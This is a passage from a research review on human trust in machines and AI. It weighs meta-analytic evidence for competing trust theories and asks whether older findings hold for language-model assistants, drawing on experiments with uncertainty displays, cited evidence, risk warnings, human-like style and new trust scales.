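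Colquitt and colleagues also left out trust questionnaires that included items on ability, benevolence or integrity, because the overlap in items would itself have produced a correlation between those qualities and trust. Analysts of trust in machines would need to do the same, since the popular Jian scale has items on reliability and integrity.

### Disposition, risk and missing evidence

The evidence on disposition is mixed. A favourable attitude to technology correlates strongly with trust in AI, while age, gender and conscientiousness have average correlations close to zero. This is little evidence against Hoff and Bashir's theory, which allows some traits to matter more than others. The theory would be easier to test if it specified in advance which traits matter, and when.

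Mayer and colleagues expect propensity to affect trust before a person has information about the other party, and Lee and See likewise expect predisposition to matter less as a relationship develops. Most studies measured trust after an interaction, when the effect should already have faded. A weak average is therefore compatible with a strong effect at the start. For example, if propensity correlated .40 with trust before people used a machine and .04 afterwards, an equal mixture of the two kinds of study would average .22, the same as if the correlation were .22 in every study.

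The theories differ more clearly on risk. Mayer and colleagues say people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, so risk affects what people do but need not change how much they trust. Lee and See also say perceived risk combines with trust to shape intentions. In the situational layer of Hoff and Bashir's model, however, features of the task can change trust itself. Yu's average correlation of .03 between risk and trust in AI seems to favour the first two theories, but the correlation of .59 in offline studies favours Hoff and Bashir's.

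A nonsignificant result can mean that a factor has little effect or that nobody has measured its effect well enough.

| Factor | Pooled evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| User's gender, trust in AI | r = .04 (−.01 to .10), with little variation between settings | little effect in nearly any setting |
| Risk of the task, trust in AI | r = .03 (−.07 to .13), with wide variation between settings | little effect on average, but possibly large effects in some settings |
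| Risk, experiments on trust between people | d = 0.30 (−0.34 to 0.95), from four effects | no conclusion |
| Designers' purpose, trust in machines | few experiments | no conclusion |

The figure for risk between people, 0.30, comes from *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes it as "no effect" and calls this concerning, because most definitions of trust involve risk. But 0.30 is not especially small, and its interval includes a large positive effect. The estimate is also based on only four effects, too few to challenge those definitions.

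### Reputation and closeness between people

The 2023 meta-analysis covers 338 studies and 2,185 effects, but only 60 of the effects come from experiments. These 60 were sorted into ten categories, two of which had a significant average effect. People considered someone more trustworthy if that person had a good reputation (d = 0.37, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.51, from 17 effects) or a close relationship with them (d = 0.22, 0.07 to 0.38, from five effects). These two predictors have the best experimental support. The gender of the trusted person had a larger average effect, 0.71, but its interval runs from −1.79 to 3.22.

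The interval for reputation is too narrow because, like the intervals in the 2011 analysis of robots, it leaves out differences between studies. Using the published total variance widens it to −0.02 to 0.76. The results for closeness varied no more than expected by chance, so its interval does not need widening.

The experimental results don't show that reputation matters more than ability, because none of the ten experimental categories concerned ability. In the correlational data, Hancock and colleagues combined ability, benevolence and integrity into a single factor, so their separate roles can't be tested. In some of the "reputation" experiments, people rated someone who had behaved either dishonestly or altruistically. That is close to varying integrity and benevolence, so the reputation result gives the theory of Mayer and colleagues some indirect support.

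Reputation can affect how people respond to machines too. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings from a system that gave false alarms. Gossip that understated how often the false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

Closeness is less certain to have an equivalent, because trust between people goes both ways. In another experiment that Lee and See describe, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump. Some thought they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to a human colleague, though the same program ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to hand control to the supposed colleague, but this belief made no difference to whether they handed it to the machine.

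### Why sorting factors is not a theory

The division into human, machine and context factors, which Hancock's first team used in 2011, does not compete with these theories because it classifies results without predicting them. For example, a machine's errors are a machine factor whether they lower trust, raise it or make no difference.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, use much the same scheme to organise research on trust in people, automation and AI. It suits all three because nearly anything that affects trust is a feature of the person who trusts, the person or thing they trust, or the setting. For the same reason, no finding could contradict it. The 2021 meta-analysis found significant predictors of trust in AI in every category, which showed that each category contained something related to trust, but not how the factors work together,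 how quickly trust changes or whether it recovers after a failure.

Hoff and Bashir's layers are also partly a way to sort the factors that affect trust. The claim that learned trust changes with experience goes beyond sorting, but researchers can test it only by following people over time.

### Feedback and interactions

Lee and See argue that trust and use affect each other. People who trust a machine use it, see how well it works and may come to trust it more, while those who distrust it may leave it off and never find out that it works. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which the outcome of taking a risk changes a person's view of the other party.

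An average effect can't test this. Suppose two operators rate their trust in a reliable machine at 52 and 48 out of 100. Each uses it only if their trust is at least 50, and every successful use adds 5 points. After six rounds, the first operator's trust is 82 and the second's is still 48. The gap has grown from 4 points to 34, although the machine is the same for both. Averaging a study that measured trust at the start with one that measured it at the end would give a gap of 19 points and hide the process that produced the change.

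Some individual experiments do record such changes. Lee and See report that an equation that included the lasting effects of past trust and faults accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' overall patterns of reliance. They also cite evidence that trust holds up better when a machine starts out reliable and then deteriorates than when it starts out unreliable and then improves. People could therefore trust two machines differently even if the machines have the same average accuracy.

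Pooled averages have the same limitation with interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Mayer and colleagues suggest that a lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust even when the other two are high. The next table gives invented trust scores on a seven-point scale for two possible versions of this relationship.

| | Neither able nor benevolent | Able only | Benevolent only | Both | Average effect of ability |
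|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two simply add up | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Each matters more with the other | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

In the first version, ability always adds 2 points. In the second, it adds 1 point without benevolence and 3 points with it. A meta-analysis that reports only the average effect of ability would show an effect of 2 points in both cases.

Experiments have found that factors affecting trust can interact. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Averaging the two groups would understate the effect of errors in the familiar city and overstate it in the unfamiliar one.

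### Data that would separate the theories

The most useful experiments would vary a machine's performance, process and purpose independently. Researchers could give everyone the same medical program, with the same accuracy and explanations, but tell some participants that a hospital built it to detect disease early and others that a drug company built it to increase sales. If trust depends only on performance and process, the two groups should trust the program equally. Lee and See's theory would predict a difference, as would Mayer and colleagues'.

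Those two theories are harder to separate. A study could test them with a lending program that predicts repayment well and comes with a clear explanation of its method, but bases its decisions partly on applicants' postcodes. Participants who consider this unfair should doubt the program's integrity, as Mayer and colleagues define it. Under Lee and See's theory, people should trust a method that they understand and that achieves their goals. A defender of their theory could reply that fairness is one of those goals, so researchers would have to ask participants about their goals beforehand.

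Experiments could also vary the order in which people learn different things about a machine. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter early and benevolence later, because it takes time to find out whether someone cares. But people are often told a machine's purpose at the start, and Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators' trust was based first on faith in the machine and last on its predictability. They conclude that trust depends on the information available rather than developing in fixed stages. Researchers could test this by describing a machine's purpose to some people at the start and to others after several sessions.

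Researchers could test the feedback loop by showing some participants the machine's results only when they use it, and showing others the results every time. If Lee and See are right, early differences in trust should tend to persist or grow in the first group and shrink in the second. Differences that persisted even when everyone saw the same results would suggest that disposition has a lasting influence of its own.

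All these designs require researchers to measure trust repeatedly. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues say in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* that most research has not done this. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) measured trust repeatedly in a driving simulator while varying malfunctions and how much drivers knew about the system.

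*The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) offers a model for studying trust over longer periods, drawn from research on people. Mayer and Davis followed employees of one organisation for 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system increased trust in top management. Changes in employees' beliefs about management's ability, benevolence and integrity explained the link between their views of the system and their trust. A similar study could follow hospital staff before and after a change to a diagnostic program. If such studies reported their repeated measurements and full correlation tables, meta-analysts could pool estimates of how fast trust changes and how the three beliefs relate to one another.

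## Whether the findings hold for language-model assistants

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can write an answer to almost any question. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. Neither the 2021 meta-analysis of AI nor Yu's covers such assistants, though many people now use them for serious purposes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used one for health information or advice in the past year.

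### How they differ from the older machines

The automated aid in Ross's experiment only labeled video clips, but a single language-model assistant may plan a meal, explain a blood test and keep a lonely person company. In Lee and See's terms, which Baltes and colleagues explain in their review, trust has high *specificity* if it depends on the particular function or situation instead of the machine as a whole. Suppose an assistant is right about 98 percent of recipes and 70 percent of drug interactions. Someone who expects it to be right 84 percent of the time on both trusts it too little on recipes and too much on drug interactions, even though 84 percent is the correct average. The older pooled results mostly treat trust in a machine as a single quantity, so they can't show such differences between tasks. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) notes that few studies have mapped how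 trust varies by task.

An assistant's accuracy also varies within a task, depending on the subject and wording of the question. That makes the older estimates of how reliability affects trust hard to apply. Ross could set an aid's reliability at 75 or 95 percent and measure the difference in trust, but an assistant has no single reliability level that a researcher could set.

The older theories assume that people learn how good a machine is by using it. An operator can see a pump fail, but someone who asks an assistant about a medicine may never find out that the answer was wrong. Someone who checks one answer in ten needs 100 answers to learn as much as an operator learns from seeing ten results, and ten are often too few to tell a good machine from a slightly worse one. Until they have checked enough answers, people may judge by appearances. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with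 LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust answers that contain references, even irrelevant or invented ones, and trust usually falls once they check them.

The findings on human likeness may not hold for language-model assistants, because the older experiments often compared a human-like machine with a plainly mechanical one, and these assistants all write like people. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with the model GPT-4o, which they had instructed not to pretend to be human. Almost 68 percent still rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75 percent rated it as conscious. Adding a name and a friendly manner to such a system is a smaller change than giving an industrial robot a face.

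Finally, developers keep replacing the models. Several of the experiments described below used GPT-4o or its smaller version, both from 2024, and as of December 2026 the leading assistants are much more capable. These changes cast doubt on older findings about experience, since what a user has learned about one version may be wrong for the next. Someone who stopped asking an assistant to do arithmetic because it made mistakes may never discover that a later version does it well. Measurements of average trust in a named product will also go out of date quickly, as those of attitudes to AI in general have.

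### Meta-analyses of chatbots

*Bridging the trust gap* (Gupta and Chauhan, 2026) is the closest meta-analysis by subject and covers 40 English-language publications up to December 2024. Gupta and Chauhan propose that useful, easy-to-use and well-run systems earn trust directly, while features such as empathetic replies and interactivity raise trust indirectly by making a chatbot seem more human. The pooled correlations were positive for both routes. However, the abstract doesn't give effect sizes or the number of publications that studied language models rather than scripted chatbots, which choose from prewritten replies.

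Zhang and colleagues do give estimates, from 65 articles with 106 effects and 44,803 participants. They also compared Eastern with Western users, and practical uses such as health care and finance with leisure uses such as shopping and household assistants. A dash means they found no significant difference.

| Factor | r with trust | Eastern users | Western users | Practical uses | Leisure uses |
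|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence | .45 | – | – | – | – |
| Sense of a social presence | .44 | .45 | .17 | – | – |
| Performance | .43 | .49 | .23 | .58 | .29 |
| Usefulness | .42 | .69 | .23 | – | – |
| Ease of use | .32 | – | – | – | – |
| Human likeness | .28 | .35 | .18 | .16 | .35 |
| Perceived risk | −.34 | – | – | – | – |

The contrast between practical and leisure uses is the most relevant result here. Performance ranks far above human likeness in practical uses but slightly below it in leisure uses. If that is right, no single ranking of factors applies to an assistant that people use for both. The evidence is thin, though, because the 106 effects cover eight relationships, an average of about 13 each, before any division into subgroups.

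The correlations are also approximate. When a study reported only a regression coefficient (β), Zhang and colleagues converted it to a correlation using r = 0.98β + 0.05 if β was zero or more. The 0.05 is a rough allowance for the other variables in the regression, but it turns a coefficient of zero into a correlation of 0.05.

The two teams agree that human likeness is more strongly linked to trust in Eastern cultures. They disagree about usefulness. Gupta and Chauhan found that it matters more in Western cultures, while Zhang and colleagues found that it matters much more in Eastern ones. Different mixes of countries or products could explain the disagreement, but until the cause is known, neither result is a good guide for designers.

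Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of their studies used language models either. They included research published from 2015 to July 2024 on any assistant that could hold a conversation by text or voice, and most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The count matters because an average across language models and older assistants can hide a large difference between them. For instance, if performance correlated .30 with trust in 20 articles on language models and .49 in 45 articles on older assistants, the overall average would be the published .43.

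Two other meta-analyses concern acceptance more than trust. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* covers only a language-model assistant, but its main outcome is adoption. Fares and Lee, in the *Journal of Consumer Behaviour*, pooled research on conversational bots and found that human-like features made the bots more enjoyable but did not necessarily foster trust. This finding is less favourable to human likeness than those of the other two analyses.

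Pooling more studies may not help much until researchers measure the same thing. In *Trust in AI chatbots*, Ng and Zhang (2025) reviewed 40 articles without pooling their results and found inconsistent definitions and measures of trust.

### Displays of confidence and wrong answers

Experiments on language models are better evidence than these mixed averages. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether people use an assistant more sensibly when they can see how sure it is. The 192 participants were American graduates without medical jobs, split into four groups of 48. Each answered eight difficult two-option medical questions, after reading an answer to each that GPT-4o mini had generated in advance. Four of the model's eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

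One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words with the highest uncertainty.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 3.58 | 65.7% |
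| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 3.50 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.44 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 3.62 | 64.8% |

The shaded words made participants depend more on the AI, raising overall agreement from 67 to 73 percent, but did not significantly change their confidence in its answers or their trust in the system afterwards. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, much as in the melanoma experiment, so participants were no more accurate. The overall increase only just reached significance, and Villavicencio and colleagues tested many outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated.

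Participants who saw the diagram of reasoning steps searched the web for 25 percent of the questions, compared with 34 percent in the group with no display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answers without outside help. But these participants were no more accurate than the others, so there is no sign that they judged the answers better.

The experiment also shows how people respond to accuracy. Among participants who saw no uncertainty display, average confidence in the AI was 4.20 for its right answers and 2.80 for its wrong ones, a large difference on a five-point scale. The difference was no larger in any group that saw uncertainty scores. Participants still accepted about half of the wrong answers, as many as they would have accepted by choosing at random. They also had search tools beside the question and time to use them, so someone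 asking an assistant in a hurry would probably notice fewer errors.

The way an assistant phrases its doubt may also affect how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Evidence, explanations and warnings

Atf and Lewis found that explainability is associated with slightly more trust, but *PaperTrail* (2026), an experiment with a language model, found the reverse for one kind of transparency. Its program answers questions about research papers and shows the evidence for each claim in the answer. Twenty-six people used both this program and an ordinary version. They reported less trust in the model when they could see the evidence (d = 0.44), but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

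With 26 people, the experiment would probably have missed any change in reliance smaller than about half a standard deviation, so it doesn't show that reliance stayed the same. The fall in trust is easier to interpret, because a display of evidence can reveal that a claim has weak support, whereas a fluent explanation usually makes the answer sound better. If people had trusted the model too much, lower trust may be an improvement.

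According to experiments summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, but citations can also increase trust when they give the answer little support. The effect probably depends on whether people read the source or just notice that there is one.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested an AI fact-checker that gave explanations in ordinary language and the underlying evidence. People who trusted it more also followed its verdicts more often, with a correlation of .43. The published regression figures imply about 208 participants, which gives an interval of .31 to .53. The correlation is higher than the averages of .15 to .22 from Patton's data on older machines, though some of the older experiments found correlations at least as high. People who trusted the fact-checker more also used its explanations more often (r = .26). Those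 who trusted it less tended to turn to the evidence, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Warnings are another form of transparency. Zhou, Tu and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. On average, the cards lowered trust in the assistants for health information by 0.45 of a standard deviation, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on an assistant, which a good warning arguably should do.

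Part of the cards' effect may have come from asking participants to rate the importance of each risk, which those who saw the disclaimer did not do. Thinking about risks for several minutes could temporarily lower anyone's ratings. The experiment also did not measure whether people followed the assistant's advice, so it can't show that the warnings changed how much people depended on it.

Its results by task are more informative because they show a difference that a single trust score would have hidden. The cards changed how people compared assistants with web search for medical questions and for help with an impairment. For emotional companionship, people preferred assistants whether or not they had seen the cards.

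### Human-like style

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a second study with 2,400 people, 400 from each of six countries. Each person chatted with GPT-4o for a few minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version of the chatbot had a name, a human icon and varying response times, wrote in a warm, informal style, and asked friendly questions. The least human-like version had a robot icon and kept to the facts.

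Participants then played a game with real incentives where they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. The amounts entrusted to the two versions were almost identical (d = 0.002). The sample size implies a 95 percent interval of about −0.11 to 0.12. Xu and colleagues' average for human-like features is equivalent to a d of roughly 0.3, well outside that range. Reported trust did not rise significantly either, although people sent more messages to the human-like version (d = 0.25).

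This is strong evidence that these particular changes had little effect on average. It is weaker evidence about human likeness in general, because participants rated the most human-like version only 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale of human likeness, or about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of ratings in the first study. The changes also did not affect how competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed, which may be why trust stayed the same. Entrusting points to a chatbot is also a different kind of dependence from following its medical advice.

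The average may hide differences between countries. Some human-like versions raised reported trust in Brazil, while one lowered it in Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these results exploratory because each country had only about 100 people per version. The results do not fit the simple East-West division in the two chatbot meta-analyses, which found a stronger positive link between human likeness and trust among Eastern users.

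*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also found no detectable change in reliance when an assistant was warmer or referred to the user's background, though the user's agreeableness and knowledge of AI did predict reliance. Other experiments have found that style matters. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted language-model financial adviser more than others, although its advice was worse. Style may have a larger effect when people want advice than when they are chatting about food, or extroversion may make an adviser sound more competent. The experiments so far can't separate these explanations.

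### New trust scales

Several teams have written questionnaires specifically about trust in language models. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, surveyed 1,000 Americans and based their main analysis on the 521 who had used a language model. The six items in their final scale form two groups, "closeness" (an emotional bond with the model) and "reliance" (a reasoned judgement that it is dependable).

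Closeness resembles emotional response and reliance resembles capability-based trust, both of which are on Razin and Feigh's list of older dimensions. The evidence that closeness and reliance are separate is mixed. They correlated .77 in the first analysis, and two of the three statistics used to choose the number of dimensions supported one rather than two. De Duro and colleagues chose two partly because theories of trust between people make the same distinction.

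The name "reliance" is also misleading. The item most closely tied to it is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", and agreeing with it counts as more trust. Yet someone who always overrules the assistant could honestly agree with it. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people may have responded only to the first half of the sentence. Either way, a high score does not show that a person depends on the assistant.

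In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues asked 752 British users to judge the language model they used most on eight qualities: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws. Truthfulness and robustness are close to capability in the older list of dimensions, and fairness and legal compliance are close to structural trust. Privacy has no obvious counterpart in that list, though it matters for a program that people tell their problems to.

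The eight qualities behaved as a single dimension. Cronbach's alpha was .90, which implies an average correlation of about .53 between items. One explanation is that people who like an assistant rate it highly on everything, including qualities most users can't judge, such as how well a company protects their data. The scale may therefore measure general opinion well but be a poor way to find out which quality earns trust.

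Both scales measure trust in a model as a whole, as most older scales do. Neither would detect that someone trusts an assistant with recipes but not with medicines, so researchers studying such differences would need to ask about each task separately.

### Finding by finding

The next table judges each of the main older findings for language-model assistants, as of December 2026.

| Older finding | Judgement | Main reason |
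|---|---|---|
| People trust a machine more when it performs better | Supported for single answers; untested for overall accuracy | People had more confidence in right answers when they could check them |
| Performance matters more than other factors | Untested | No experiment compared them fairly, and the survey results vary by use |
| Human-like features raise trust a little | Contradicted for short, everyday text chats; mixed elsewhere | A large experiment found almost no effect, while most surveys of chatbots found a positive link |
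| Explanations raise trust | Largely untested | Showing the evidence for each claim lowered trust, but in only 26 people |
| Trust and dependence can change separately | Supported | Shaded words raised agreement but not reported trust |
| Trust is only weakly correlated with dependence | Uncertain | One study of an AI fact-checker found a moderate correlation |
| Age and gender make little difference to trust | Uncertain | De Duro and colleagues found more trust among younger men than older women, which mixes the two |
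| The risk of the task makes little difference on average | Untested | Warnings about risk lowered trust, but nobody varied what participants could lose |

The most important gap concerns how people judge an assistant's overall accuracy, because the older literature treats reliability as the main thing a designer can improve. Confidence in a single answer differs from trust in the assistant that gave it. A person may reject one answer as wrong and return to the assistant an hour later, trusting it as much as before, especially if they use it for something else.

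To test this, researchers could give people assistants with different error rates for several weeks and measure trust and use separately for each task. Some participants would be told whether each answer was right, and others would have to find out for themselves. If better accuracy raised trust only in the first group, the older finding would still be true, but it would not apply to much of what people ask these assistants. The model would also need to stay the same throughout, since an update would change the accuracy that participants were trying to learn.
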